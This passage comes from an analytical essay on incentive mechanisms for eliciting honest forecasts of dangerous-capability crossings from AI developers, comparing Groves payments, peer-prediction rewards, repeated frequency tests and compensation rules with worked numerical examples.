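But A privately gives B a 0.5 chance of crossing, perhaps because it thinks B's tests are bad at bringing out what a model can do. A therefore puts the chance of at least one crossing at 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65. The Groves payment charges A for B's costs and for the public's loss, so A expects −20 under strict safeguards and −32.5 under light ones. A can get strict safeguards by reporting anything above about 0.37, and any figure above 0.4 is enough whatever B reports.

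A's lie may improve the decision. If A is right about B, the lie makes the decision better by 12.5 than it would have been with honest reports. If B is right about itself, the lie makes it worse by 3.25. Either way, the regulator receives a forecast that A does not believe.

Disagreement can also push forecasts down. Suppose B reports 0.3 but A thinks B's figure should be 0.05. If A reports honestly, the regulator computes 0.51 and chooses strict safeguards. A expects harm of only 16.75 under light safeguards, and can get them by reporting less than about 0.14.

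The developers might even agree about each company's chances. Suppose both report 0.3, and each accepts the other's number. The regulator again computes a 0.51 chance that at least one will cross. But A believes that both companies depend on the same new training method, so either both will cross or neither will. It therefore puts the chance of at least one crossing at 0.3 and the expected harm of light safeguards at 15, and it understates its own forecast to avoid strict safeguards. The regulator could not detect this disagreement by comparing what each company thinks of the other's forecast, because the disagreement is only about how the two outcomes are correlated.

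All these examples assume that A would keep its opinion of B even after seeing B's report and knowing it was honest. If A had guessed 0.5 only because it knew nothing about B, it would accept B's figure of 0.05 and have no reason to exaggerate. Mezzetti's theorem covers that case. It can also cover a developer with evidence about its rival, such as A's own tests of B's released models, as long as the first report has room for that evidence and everyone agrees how to weigh it. If A can report only on itself, it has no honest way to pass the evidence on and has to work it into its own number. The theorem doesn't cover developers who draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

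### Charging for expected harm instead

A regulator might try to remove A's opinion of B from the calculation by charging A for the harm computed from the reports, whatever happens afterwards. If A and B are honest, the regulator chooses light safeguards and charges A 16.75. But if A reports zero, the computed chance of a crossing falls to 0.05 and A's charge falls to 2.5. A can therefore lower its charge by misreporting, which is the same fault that made the ordinary one-stage payment fail.

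The regulator therefore faces a dilemma. If A's bill depends on what happens to both companies, A's private view of B affects what A reports. If the bill depends only on reports, A can lower it by lying.

A mixed charge avoids part of the problem. When working out A's bill, the regulator could use what actually happened to A's model but B's *reported* chance of crossing. A would pay 50 if its own model crossed, and otherwise 50 × 0.05, or 2.5. With a 0.3 chance of crossing, it would expect to pay

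0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 16.75.

This is exactly the harm the regulator computes from honest reports, so A now compares the same two figures, 16.75 and 20. A's opinions about B and about whether the outcomes are linked no longer matter, because nothing in A's bill depends on what B's model does. The same calculation works for any number B reports, true or false. If the regulator knows the cost of the safeguards and can tell whether A has crossed, A can do no better than report its own chance honestly.

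The forecasts are honest, but the regulator makes worse decisions because it learns only each developer's view of its own model. It can't use any good evidence that A has about B. Suppose each company has a 0.3 chance of crossing, and either both cross or neither does. The regulator treats the two as independent and computes a 0.51 chance that at least one crosses, so it imposes safeguards that cost 20 to avoid an expected harm of 15.

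Asking A whether the outcomes are linked would not help, because A gains by saying that they are, whether or not it is true. If A says that they always coincide and the regulator believes it, the regulator will conclude that B's model cannot cross the threshold unless A's does. It will then choose light safeguards and charge A nothing when A's model stays below the threshold. A's expected bill is then 15, compared with 20 under strict safeguards. The mixed charge can elicit the separate probabilities, but the joint distribution is still private.

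### Asking each developer for the whole joint distribution

The regulator could ask both developers for the probability of every combination of outcomes. In the original example, suppose B accepts A's forecast of 0.3 and both think the outcomes are independent. Their honest answers would be:

| Outcome | A's probability | B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither crosses | 0.35 | 0.665 |
| Only A crosses | 0.15 | 0.285 |
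| Only B crosses | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| Both cross | 0.15 | 0.015 |

The regulator now has two joint distributions and needs one. Suppose it averages them and goes back to charging for the harm that actually occurs. A puts the chance of at least one crossing at 0.65 and B puts it at 0.335, so the average is about 0.49 and the regulator chooses strict safeguards. B thinks this is a mistake and could reverse it by submitting a table that puts the chance below 0.15. A could prevent this by submitting one that puts it above 0.8, since the average would then exceed the 0.4 threshold whatever B submitted. A can guarantee strict safeguards only because the threshold is below one half. If the threshold were 0.6, B could always get light safeguards by keeping its figure below 0.2.

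If the regulator used only A's table, A would have good reason to fill it in honestly, but the regulator would lose B's knowledge. Asking for test results instead of probabilities would only shift the disagreement to how much information A's and B's results share.

A proper scoring rule applied to all four outcomes would not need the developers to agree, but it would still fail whenever a developer had more at stake in the decision than it would lose by distorting its forecast. Even if the developers reported their tables honestly, the regulator would still have to decide whose to believe.

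### Schemes that ask for private distributions

Some mechanisms do collect probability distributions that only their owners know. *Stochastic Mechanism Design* (Ieong, So and Sundararajan, 2007) studies a planner who can commit resources early, when they are cheap, or add more later at a higher price. At the start, each player knows only a probability distribution over how much it will value the result, and reports that. Later it learns the actual value and reports that too.

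If we leave out amounts that a player's own reports cannot profitably change, player *i* receives

−*c*¹(*x*¹)

after the early decision *x*¹, and

Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(θⱼ, *x*¹, *x*²) − *c*²(*x*¹, *x*²)

after the later decision *x*². Here *c*¹ and *c*² are the planner's early and late costs, θⱼ is what player *j* reports having learned, and *v*ⱼ is the value that follows from it. Adding player *i*'s own value gives the net value to the whole group.

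The proof works backwards. Once the early decision is fixed, the rest is an ordinary Groves scheme, so each player does best by reporting its actual value, whatever the others do. Knowing this, a player choosing its first report wants the early decision with the highest expected value for the group, and it gets that decision by reporting its true distribution.

Suppose a secure testing facility costs 10 to build now and 20 to build later. A developer will need it with probability *p*, in which case it will be worth 30. Building now is worth 30*p* − 10 on average, and waiting is worth 10*p*, so the planner should build now if *p* exceeds 0.5. The developer pays the cost either way, so it wants the planner to follow this rule.

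Ieong and colleagues call the result a sequential ex post equilibrium. At each stage, telling the truth is a player's best reply if its rivals are truthful, even if the player has learned their true distributions. The researchers also show that no mechanism can always make truth-telling a dominant strategy in this setting if players never receive money and truthful players never expect to lose by taking part. This is because a rival may lie inconsistently, for example by forecasting a low value and then claiming a high one, and other players may then gain by misstating their own distributions.

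Singhal and colleagues apply this structure to electricity. Their day-ahead and next-day payments to producer *i* are

*t*¹ᵢ = *c*¹(*x*₋ᵢ) − *c*¹(*x*)

*t*²ᵢ = *c*ᵢ(*x*, *y*, θᵢ) − *l*²(*x*, *y*, θ) + *l*²(*x*₋ᵢ, *y*₋ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ).

The day-ahead decision *x* is which producers to use and how much reserve to buy, and *y* is the next day's adjustments. The operator's day-ahead cost is *c*¹, producer *i*'s own cost is *c*ᵢ, and *l*² is everyone's total cost the next day. The subscript −*i* marks what the operator would have done without producer *i*. The payment covers the producer's own cost, so its profit is the amount by which its presence lowers the whole system's cost. If it overstates its reliability and the operator buys too little reserve, its profit falls by the extra cost. A truthful producer does not lose money on average, though it can on a particular day.

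Singhal and colleagues simulated a market with five producers and demand of 100 megawatt-hours. Reserve capacity cost the operator €10 per megawatt-hour, and failing to meet demand cost €200. They found that no producer gained by misreporting its variance. They also compared the scheme with a market in which the operator has to guess the variances. In this comparison, one producer had an expected output of 20 megawatt-hours with a standard deviation of 32. Under the two-stage scheme, the operator left that producer out and bought 19 megawatt-hours of dependable power instead. The average system cost was €416, compared with €471 and €1,162 with two different wrong guesses of the variances.

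These numbers are a useful check on the algebra, and they show what honest information about uncertainty could be worth. But they come from a simulation, in which no person or company chose what to report. Each simulated producer knew its own distribution exactly and had no beliefs about any other producer's.

Both schemes also assume that the players' outcomes are independent, so the planner can build the joint distribution by multiplying the separate ones, and nobody has to know it in advance. This assumption fits poorly even for wind farms, since neighbouring farms share the weather, and it would be hard to defend for AI developers that share training methods, suppliers and staff. The schemes also require that what a player learns affect only its own costs, which already made the electricity design a poor fit for dangerous models.

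Even with independent outcomes and private costs, each player has to accept its rivals' honest forecasts. A wind farm's payment depends on the whole system's costs the next day. If the farm thinks a neighbour is overconfident, it can exaggerate its own uncertainty to make the operator buy more reserve, much as A exaggerated its forecast to bring in strict safeguards. The proofs rule this out by assuming that once players have honestly reported their private distributions, everyone calculates with those distributions.

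### Rewards for matching what rivals report

When outcomes or test results are correlated, a regulator might use the correlation to check the reports against one another. In the 1980s, the economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed how an auctioneer could use such checks to learn bidders' private information and take all of their profit. Mezzetti assumed independent signals for most of his results because earlier work had shown that efficient schemes were possible with correlated ones.

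*Informational size and two-stage mechanisms* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2015) gives a simple version. Three players each receive a private signal about which of two equally likely states is true. The signals are equally accurate and, given the state, independent. Each player reports its signal and earns a reward if its report is in the majority. The regulator publishes the probabilities implied by the reports, and the players then say what each decision would be worth to them. Nobody has to wait for the outcome, which is an advantage if a capability might take years to appear.

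Suppose each signal is right 90% of the time. A player whose rivals are honest has a 91% chance of being in the majority if it reports its signal truthfully and a 27% chance if it reports the opposite. The difference is 64 percentage points, so a reward of about 7.8 for being in the majority is enough to deter a lie that would gain the player 5 elsewhere.

This works partly because the two states are equally likely, but dangerous capabilities may be rarer. Suppose three developers test a new training method, only one such method in twenty is dangerous, and each test is right 90% of the time. A developer with a positive result should put the chance of danger at only 0.32, since most positives are false alarms. It has a 45% chance of being in the majority if it reports the positive result and a 73% chance if it reports a negative one, so the majority reward would give it a reason to hide the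 warning the regulator most needs.

McLean and Postlewaite's general formula corrects for this. If player *i* reports signal *a*ᵢ and the others report *a*₋ᵢ, its reward is

ε × *Q*(*a*₋ᵢ | *a*ᵢ) ÷ ‖*Q*(· | *a*ᵢ)‖.

*Q*(*a*₋ᵢ | *a*ᵢ) is the probability that the others have the signals they reported, given the signal that *i* reported. The denominator is the square root of the sum of the squares of these probabilities over all the signals the others could have, and ε scales the payment. In effect, the regulator turns a developer's signal into a forecast of its rivals' reports and pays the developer according to a proper scoring rule.

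With a single rival, a developer whose test is positive should assign probability 0.36 to a positive report from the rival. The developer earns 0.735ε on average if it reports honestly and 0.680ε if it claims a negative result. The difference is 0.055ε, so ε would have to be about 90 to deter a lie that would otherwise gain the developer 5.

The regulator needs *Q* to write down the formula, and the formula works only if the developer believes the same *Q*. A modest disagreement about the quality of a rival's test can reverse the incentive to report honestly. Suppose the developer privately thinks that the rival's test misses half of all dangerous methods. It then expects a positive report from the rival with probability 0.23. When that probability is below about 0.24, the developer earns more by hiding its own positive result.

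McLean and Postlewaite (2013) explain in *Implementation with Interdependent Valuations* that Crémer and McLean's method of extracting all the profit relies on linear independence, meaning that a player's beliefs about its rivals after one private signal cannot be a weighted combination of its beliefs after other signals. McLean and Postlewaite require only that different signals lead to different beliefs. If signals are independent, a player's own signal tells it nothing about its rivals' signals, so the rewards cannot work. These methods therefore need outcomes or evidence to be linked in a known way, while the electricity scheme needs them to be unlinked. A regulator that doesn't know how developers' results are related cannot safely rely on either.

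McLean and Postlewaite call common knowledge of such probabilities "a heroic assumption in nearly all problems". They partly relax it for cases with two states and noisy signals, where the players and the regulator need to know only the range in which the signals' accuracy lies. In the example with equally likely states, if everyone knows only that accuracy is at least 70%, the regulator can set the reward for the worst case, 70%. Honesty then raises the chance of being in the majority by at least 16 percentage points, so deterring a lie worth 5 takes a reward of about 31. The players still have to agree that the states are equally likely and that the tests' errors are independent of each other.

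Later work has reduced the information required in other ways. In *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities*, Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite (2023) consider telecoms firms competing for radio spectrum whose value depends on a pending change in regulation. The firms need no beliefs about what spectrum is worth to their rivals or how much interference their rivals would suffer, but all the firms and the regulator must still know the joint distribution of the regulatory outcome and the firms' signals about it.

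The rewards also suit industries in which no single company knows much that the others don't. McLean and Postlewaite prove that a player's gain from lying is limited by how far its report can move the probabilities when everyone else is honest. As more players have independent evidence about the same state, each has less influence, and the total reward needed for honesty shrinks towards zero. A developer's unpublished tests may be nearly all the evidence about its next model, which would give it a large influence on that forecast and require a large reward.

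Large rewards based on rivals' reports would give developers a reason to find out those reports in advance. McLean and Postlewaite point out that players have a reason to spy on one another whenever telling the truth is best only on average. In the example with a single rival, suppose a developer has a positive result and learns that its rival is about to report a negative one. The developer would earn 0.993ε by also reporting a negative result and 0.874ε by telling the truth. A regulator would struggle to keep such information from spreading in an industry where researchers often move between companies.

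## Repeated forecasts checked against how often things happen

A regulator that collects forecasts only once has to assume something about how the developers' results are related. If it collected them many times, it could compare each developer's forecasts with what then happened. Satchidanandan and Dahleh designed a mechanism based on this comparison for electricity markets, which repeat every day. Each player's outcomes and their probability distribution are private, and players can hold different beliefs about one another. A developer that privately gives its rival a 0.5 chance of crossing a threshold can still base its plans on the rival's report of 0.05, because over many rounds the penalties ruin any player whose reported outcomes don't match its forecast.

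### Two payments in every round

Each player reports its distribution once, before the first round. In every round, the planner makes an early decision based on these forecasts. Each player then sees its own outcome and reports it, and the planner makes a second decision in response.

The first payment is a Groves payment calculated entirely from the forecasts. Let *W*(*r*) be the highest total value that the planner can expect to achieve given the reported distributions *r*, after its own costs, and let *W*(*r*₋ᵢ) be the same total if player *i* were absent. Player *i* pays

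*W*(*r*₋ᵢ) − (expected value to everyone else, less the planner's costs).

The second payment corrects for player *i*'s own result. It pays

(value it reports this round) − (value its forecast implied on average) + any penalty.

After both payments, player *i* is left with

*W*(*r*) − *W*(*r*₋ᵢ) + (its real value − its reported value) − any penalty.

For an honest player, the bracketed term is zero, so the player receives what its presence adds to the group's expected value. This amount is the same in a good round as in a bad one.

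The secure testing facility from the earlier example costs 10 to build early or 20 late, and is worth 30 to a developer that needs it. If the decision to build it comes up anew each round, a developer that needs it with probability 0.4, and reports that probability truthfully, ends every round with 4. But if nothing tied its two reports together, the developer could forecast a probability of 1, then claim every time that it hadn't needed the facility, and average 32 a round.

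A test of frequencies stops this. A developer that forecasts a probability of 1 now has to report a need in every round, including the 60% in which it has none, and each false claim costs it 30, so its average falls to 2. Understating the probability doesn't help either. If it forecasts 0.1, it can claim the facility in only a tenth of the rounds, and it averages 1.

### Two tests and a growing penalty

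After *n* rounds, the planner works out how often each player has reported each outcome and subtracts the probability the player had forecast for it. If the difference reaches a set tolerance, the player pays a penalty.

The other test is for detecting coordination. Players can see the planner's past decisions and could use them as a shared signal for when to lie, while keeping their overall frequencies correct. The planner calculates the share of rounds in which player *i* reported a given outcome while the others reported a given combination. It then subtracts the product of the probability that *i* forecast for that outcome and the share of rounds in which the others reported that combination. The result should be close to zero if *i*'s reports are unrelated to everyone else's. A result far from zero brings the same penalty.

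Chance alone makes an observed frequency stray from the true probability, typically by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. If the tolerance shrank that fast, honest players would go on failing forever. If it didn't shrink to zero, liars would always have some room. Satchidanandan and Dahleh choose a rate slightly slower than 1/√*n*, with a tolerance of at least

√[ln(2*n*¹⁺ᵞ) ÷ (2*n*)],

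where γ is any positive number. The penalty has to grow faster than the number of rounds, as *n*² does, for example. A player that fails only finitely many times then pays an average penalty that tends to zero, while the average for a player that keeps failing grows without limit.

### Why honesty wins in the long run

Satchidanandan and Dahleh call the result a dominant strategy non-bankrupting equilibrium. A strategy is non-bankrupting if it can never drive the player's long-run average payoff to minus infinity, whatever the other players do. In this equilibrium, telling the truth is a best reply to any combination of non-bankrupting strategies by the other players. Each player has to trust only that its rivals will use such strategies, whereas Mezzetti's ex post equilibrium requires it to trust that they are honest.

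The proof has three steps. The first shows that an honest player almost always passes. Its chance of failing any one comparison in round *n* is at most 1/*n*¹⁺ᵞ, by a standard bound on averages. These chances have a finite sum, so an honest player fails only finitely many times, and its average penalty is zero.

Second, every rival that avoids ruin must also pass in all but finitely many rounds. In the long run, its reported outcomes match the frequencies it forecast and look independent of everyone else's. The planner cannot tell a careful liar from an honest player whose true distribution is the one the liar reported, and both affect player *i* in the same way.

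Third, suppose player *i* uses a rule to turn its real outcomes into false reports that pass the tests. If *i* were honest, the planner could apply the same rule to *i*'s reports and reach the same decisions, so the decisions it chooses instead must have at least as high a total value. The payments give *i* that total minus an amount *i* cannot change, so *i* gains nothing by lying.

Honest players also never lose money in the long run if each player's presence raises the group's total value. A developer whose model mostly endangers other people would not meet that condition, so it would lose money on average even if it were honest.

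Satchidanandan, Roozbehani and Dahleh (2022), in *A Two-Stage Mechanism for Demand Response Markets*, applied the design to customers who cut their electricity use when power is short. They simulated 10,000 customers over 1,000 days. Offering everyone a fixed rebate per unit saved, as some European trials have done, led to a total cost almost three times as high as under the mechanism, even though the rebate operator had the advantage of knowing how much each customer would otherwise have used. But as in the wind-farm simulation, the researchers assumed that participants were honest under the mechanism and did not test whether they would be.

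### Twenty-three years to catch a large lie

Both tests compare a player's forecast with outcomes that players report themselves. An AI developer could defeat both tests and the wind-farm scheme by forecasting no crossing and never reporting one. The rest of this section therefore assumes that the regulator can see for itself whether a crossing has happened.

Even then, the first test is slow. The table uses γ = 1 and two forecasts a year, the pace members of the European taskforce reportedly discussed.

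| Rounds | Years | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.41 |
| 47 | 23.5 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.085 |

Suppose a developer has a 0.4 chance of crossing in each round and always forecasts 0.1. If crossings come at the expected rate, the gap of 0.3 falls outside the tolerance only after 47 rounds, or more than 23 years. An unusual run of crossings could expose the developer sooner, but after ten years the chance that the gap is outside the tolerance is only about 13%.

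Meanwhile, the developer gains by lying. In the running example, the first payment is based on the developer's own forecast, so reporting 0.1 gets it light safeguards and a charge of 5, instead of strict safeguards at a cost of 10. It gains 5 in every round, or 230 over 46 rounds, while the public faces an expected harm of 20 each time.

A smaller γ makes the test quicker but less fair to honest developers. With γ = 0.1, the same lie falls outside the tolerance after 24 rounds instead of 47. But for each frequency the regulator checks, the proof's upper limit on an honest developer's expected number of failures rises from about 1.6 to about 10.6.

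Some of those failures would come early. An honest developer that forecasts 0.1 and crosses in the first round is off by 0.9, while the tolerance with γ = 1 is 0.59. The regulator could suspend the tests for the first few rounds, or the first thousand, without affecting the theorem, but AI forecasting may never get past the early rounds.

Small lies would go undetected for much longer. In *An Efficient and Incentive-Compatible Mechanism for Energy Storage Markets*, Satchidanandan and Dahleh (2020) give the example of an electric car whose owner leases its battery to the grid. The car has a 0.21 chance of leaving early. If the owner reports 0.19, the operator stores energy in the car when it would have been cheaper not to. With γ = 1, a gap of 0.02 would take about 26,300 rounds to fall outside the tolerance. That is 72 years of daily reports in the kind of market they designed the mechanism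 for.

### Chances that change from round to round

The basic theorem assumes that each player's distribution stays the same in every round. A developer's chance of crossing its next tier in the coming six months will surely change as it buys more chips, finds better methods or gets closer to the tier. Once it has crossed, the question is about a different tier.

The 2020 paper's remedy is to sort rounds into a finite number of bins, each containing rounds with the same reported distributions, and to run a separate copy of the mechanism in each. The demand-response version allows the number of distinct distributions to grow, as long as its ratio to the number of rounds tends to zero. Either way, each bin needs enough rounds of its own. If a developer spread its forecasts evenly over ten bins, collecting 47 rounds in each would take 470 rounds, or 235 years at two rounds a year.

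A developer could also pass the frequency test by putting every forecast in the same bin. Suppose its real chance of a crossing is 0.05 in five rounds out of six and 0.65 in the sixth. If it reports the average, 0.15, every time, its forecasts will keep matching the observed frequency, so the test will never detect the lie. The forecasts will also stay below the 0.2 that would trigger strict safeguards, even in the rounds when a crossing is more likely than not. Only the Groves payment discourages this lie, because it charges the developer 7.5 a round for expected harm, while honesty would cost it 3.75 on average.

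Comparing forecasts with frequencies bin by bin tests calibration. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 0.3 happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Such tests can reward dishonest forecasts. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) shows that in some settings an honest forecaster's distance from perfect calibration grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, while a strategic forecaster can keep its distance far smaller. One way to do this is to mispredict later events on purpose so that the new errors cancel old ones. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes scoring a random sample of the rounds as a remedy, but also identifies a calibration measure that rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty.

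### When honest developers move together

Under the second test, any lasting relationship between players' outcomes counts as a sign of cheating. Suppose developers A and B each have a 0.4 chance of crossing in every round, and both depend on the same training methods, so either both cross or neither does. Both honestly forecast 0.4 and pass the frequency test. But they cross together in 40% of rounds, while independent outcomes would have them cross together in 16% (0.4 × 0.4). The gap of 0.24 exceeds the tolerance after about 83 rounds. From then on, they keep failing the independence test, and the growing penalty eventually ruins them.

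With a weaker correlation, the developers would still fail the test, but later. If they crossed together in 24% of rounds instead of 16%, the gap of 0.08 would exceed the tolerance after about 1,160 rounds. Because the tolerance shrinks to zero, any lasting correlation would eventually make them fail. They could avoid this only by changing when they cross, for instance by holding back a model when a rival is about to finish a similar one. Slowing down might sometimes be welcome, but here they would be doing it to satisfy a statistical test.

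At two rounds a year, 83 rounds would take more than 41 years, so the test would be unlikely to ruin anyone. It would be equally slow to detect real collusion. Satchidanandan and Dahleh call correlated players an important generalisation and leave it to future work. The regulator could compare the joint frequencies with the correlation it expects, but it would then have to know the joint distribution, which the mechanism was supposed to make unnecessary.

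### A lie that costs nothing on average

The theorem is about payoffs averaged over infinitely many rounds, so no finite number of rounds affects the average. A developer could lie in each of the first hundred rounds and then be honest forever, and its average payoff would be the same as if it had always told the truth.

Satchidanandan and Dahleh's definition of truthfulness allows some false reports. They count a player as truthful if it forecasts its distribution honestly and reports its outcomes honestly in "almost all" rounds, meaning that the share of false reports tends to zero. A player could falsify its outcome in every round whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), which amounts to a thousand lies in the first million rounds, and still qualify.

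That is harmless in a market where each day matters about equally, but with AI, a single round could matter more than the rest combined. If a developer forecasts honestly for years and then understates its chances just before its models cross a dangerous threshold, the long-run average barely changes, but the regulator has prepared for the wrong thing. The developer may also gain most from understating its chances in that round, and the frequency test would show at most one surprising result.

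### Many questions at once

If waiting for more rounds takes too long, the regulator could ask more questions in each. It might ask a developer for 200 forecasts at once, each about whether its next model will reach a certain score on a different benchmark. With γ = 1, the tolerance after 200 independent questions is 0.168, so a developer that forecast 0.1 for every question when the true probability was 0.4 would almost certainly fail the test in one round.

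Economists have studied this kind of pooling without any payments. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) have players decide many similar questions together and limit how often they can make each claim. In their simplest example, two people vote on two issues, and each cares either strongly or weakly about each one. Without a limit, both would always claim to care strongly, so the rule makes each of them mark one issue as strong and the other as weak. When the two disagree and one cares more, a simple vote with coin flips for ties goes against the person who cares more half the time, while this rule does so a quarter of the time. As the number of independent questions grows, the share of lies approaches zero. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later had to loosen a bound in the paper's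 definition of approximate truthfulness, but this conclusion still holds.

In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) calculate how often a quota leads to wrong decisions when the number of questions is limited. If a doctor has 200 patients and a quota fixes how often she may prescribe each of three drugs, on average at most 10% of her patients will get the wrong drug. If she has many patients and the quota understates the need for one drug by a percentage point, fewer than 2% will. A mismatch between the quota and the real cases can cause more errors than its size suggests, because it can set off a "cascade of lies". For example, if a grading curve allows too few As, a teacher may give a B to a student who deserves an A, which pushes another student down to a C.

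These quotas share an advantage with the repeated mechanism. Whatever a player believes about its rivals, it knows that their reports have to satisfy the quota. But to set the quota, a regulator would need to know in advance what share of the 200 benchmark questions will come out yes, which is much of what it wants to learn. Satchidanandan and Dahleh avoid this by using each player's own forecast as its quota, with penalties to enforce it.

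Pooling also lets the developer choose where to lie. Suppose the true chance is 0.4 for all 200 events, and the regulator compares the average forecast with the share of events that happen. Lowering 40 forecasts to zero would shift the average by only 0.08, less than half the tolerance. The developer would naturally pick the 40 forecasts most likely to trigger safeguards. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proves that when a forecaster submits all its forecasts in one batch, some calibration measures give it no reason to shade them to improve its score. Using such a measure could remove one reason to lie, but the developer would still have an interest in avoiding safeguards.

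Correlated errors are a more basic obstacle. Suppose the results all depend partly on whether a new training method works, and it has an even chance of working. If it works, the next model has a 0.6 chance of reaching each benchmark score, and if it fails, the chance is 0.2. An honest developer forecasts 0.4 for every question. But the share that comes true will be close to either 0.6 or 0.2. Either way, the forecast is off by about 0.2 and the tolerance is only 0.168, so the honest developer would fail about 85% of the time. A developer that forecast 0.1 for every question would fail only about half the time, because it would pass whenever the method didn't work.

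In this example, the 200 questions hold about as much information on the developer's honesty as six independent ones, and adding thousands more would hardly help. Similar errors arise even when measuring a single model. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing model evaluations, cites earlier work by Miller and states that standard errors that allow for repeated sampling of the same question can be more than three times as large as those usually reported. An error three times as large would reduce 200 answers to the equivalent of about 22. Surprises that affect a whole model would add further error.

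The regulator could let the developer describe the shared risk by forecasting a 50% chance that the share will be near 0.6 and a 50% chance that it will be near 0.2. An honest developer would then no longer fail the check. But the training method either works or doesn't, so the regulator would see only one outcome per period to check those odds against, however many benchmarks it asked about.

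## Theory for developers with other interests at stake

Because there are so few outcomes to check forecasts against, the payments have to give developers a reason to be honest. A payment does this only if it outweighs everything else the developer stands to gain from its forecast. The Groves payment does so when the developer's only other interest is the cost of safeguards. But real companies also have limited money, shareholders, some control over what their models do and when, and perhaps a dislike of risk.

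### Refunding the developer's interest in the decision

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain looks likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If she pays him by an ordinary proper scoring rule, he will exaggerate the chance of rain whenever his real forecast falls a little short of her threshold. Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule:

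payment = proper score − value of the decision to the forecaster.

The payment is a proper score minus the decision's value to the forecaster. The forecaster also gets that value from the decision itself, so the two cancel and leave only the proper score. Boutilier proves that when the decision maker knows the forecaster's interest, every rule that makes honesty the forecaster's best choice has this form.

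In the running example, strict safeguards cost the developer 10, and the regulator imposes them when the forecast is above 0.2. Subtracting the developer's value of −10 means refunding that cost. Suppose the regulator skips the refund and charges only the quadratic loss multiplied by a scale *S*. A developer that believes 0.4 can then avoid the safeguards by reporting just under 0.2. This saves it 10 and adds about 0.2² × *S*, or 0.04*S*, to its expected charge, so *S* must be at least 250 to remove the incentive to lie. At *S* = 250, developers with beliefs between 0.2 and 0.4 still gain by reporting just under 0.2. Deterring one that believes 0.21 takes a scale of 100,000, and deterring one that believes 0.2 + ε takes 10/ε², so no finite scale works for every belief above 0.2.

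The problem is a jump in the developer's expected payoff. For any fixed report, the developer pays one amount if the model crosses the threshold and another if it doesn't, so the developer's expected payoff is a straight line in *p*. If honesty is always best, an honest developer's expected payoff is on the highest of these lines at every *p*, which means it can bend but not jump. Without a refund, the score drops by 10 as soon as *p* passes 0.2, so honesty can't always be best. The Groves payment avoids the jump because an honest developer expects the larger of −10 and −50*p*, which are equal at 0.2. It is a compensation rule in Boutilier's sense, with those two lines as its proper score.

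### When the regulator has to guess the interest

A regulator will rarely know exactly what safeguards cost a company. Boutilier assumes the regulator knows each decision's value to the forecaster to within a range of width δ. The forecaster can then gain at most 2δ by lying, because the regulator might undervalue one decision by δ and overvalue the other by δ. If the regulator always takes the same point in each range as its estimate, such as the midpoint, the limit falls to δ.

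Suppose the regulator knows that strict safeguards cost between 8 and 12, refunds 10, and charges the quadratic loss with a scale of 250. Boutilier's limit on the gain from lying is 4, but the actual limit here is 2 because light safeguards are known to cost nothing and the refund is wrong by at most 2. A lie of size *d* costs 250*d*², so no developer will shade its forecast by more than about 0.09. A developer whose true cost is 12 might get light safeguards while believing the probability is 0.29, but the expected harm of 14.5 is only 2.5 more than the cost of strict safeguards. Lies near a threshold do limited damage because the two decisions are nearly equally good there. Boutilier therefore suggests making the score steep near the thresholds and saving money elsewhere.

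Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, reach a bleaker conclusion about interests the decision maker doesn't know. They study a city that consults experts on flood risk before deciding how much to spend on barriers. Some experts own property that the barriers would devalue, and others have ties to construction firms. Whatever the payment rule, for some beliefs the decision will differ from the one honest reports would produce by at least

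(total size of the interests ÷ payment budget) × sensitivity of the decision to the forecasts.

A larger budget shrinks the distortion but never removes it. This result doesn't contradict the Groves proof, because the experts in this model report only a probability and the city's ideal decision doesn't depend on what they want.

A developer can gain from a much larger lie when the decision switches at a threshold than when it responds gradually to the forecast. If the cost of safeguards rose smoothly from 0 to 10 as the forecast rose from 0 to 1, a developer facing a scale of 250 would gain 10*d* and lose 250*d*² by lowering its forecast by *d*. It would do best to lower its forecast by 0.02, compared with up to 0.2 under the threshold.

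Wüthrich and colleagues are more optimistic about bribes, because a rational briber stops paying once the bribe needed to change a report costs more than the changed decision is worth. A large enough finite budget for paying experts can therefore keep them honest. That might favour a panel of outside forecasters over the developers, at least where outsiders know enough. Adding forecasters also reduces the distortion, but usually only the developer is well informed about an unreleased model.

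Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, studies a firm whose division manager privately knows both the chance of high demand and her stake in an expansion, meaning what it is worth to her. His first theorem says that if the same two distinct stakes are possible at every forecast, any rule that asks only for the forecast and makes honesty optimal must ignore the forecast when choosing the action. The theorem assumes that the manager cares about expected money and that the firm can observe demand whether or not it expands. Under the same conditions, a regulator that asked a developer only for a forecast could make honesty optimal only by giving up the use of that forecast in choosing its action.

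To see why, suppose in the developer example that strict safeguards cost one developer 5 and another 15. For both to report honestly on either side of the 0.2 threshold, each must be indifferent between the two decisions at exactly 0.2. The difference in expected charges between the decisions would then have to be 5 for one developer and 15 for the other, which is impossible because both face the same charges. If the regulator asked for their costs but kept the same threshold, each would report whichever cost brought it the better payment.

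The solution is to let each developer's stake affect the decision. Under the Groves payment, both developers face the same choice: accept strict safeguards, or take light ones and pay 50 after a crossing. The first developer chooses strict safeguards when its probability of a crossing is above 0.1, and the second when its probability is above 0.3. Both choices are efficient.

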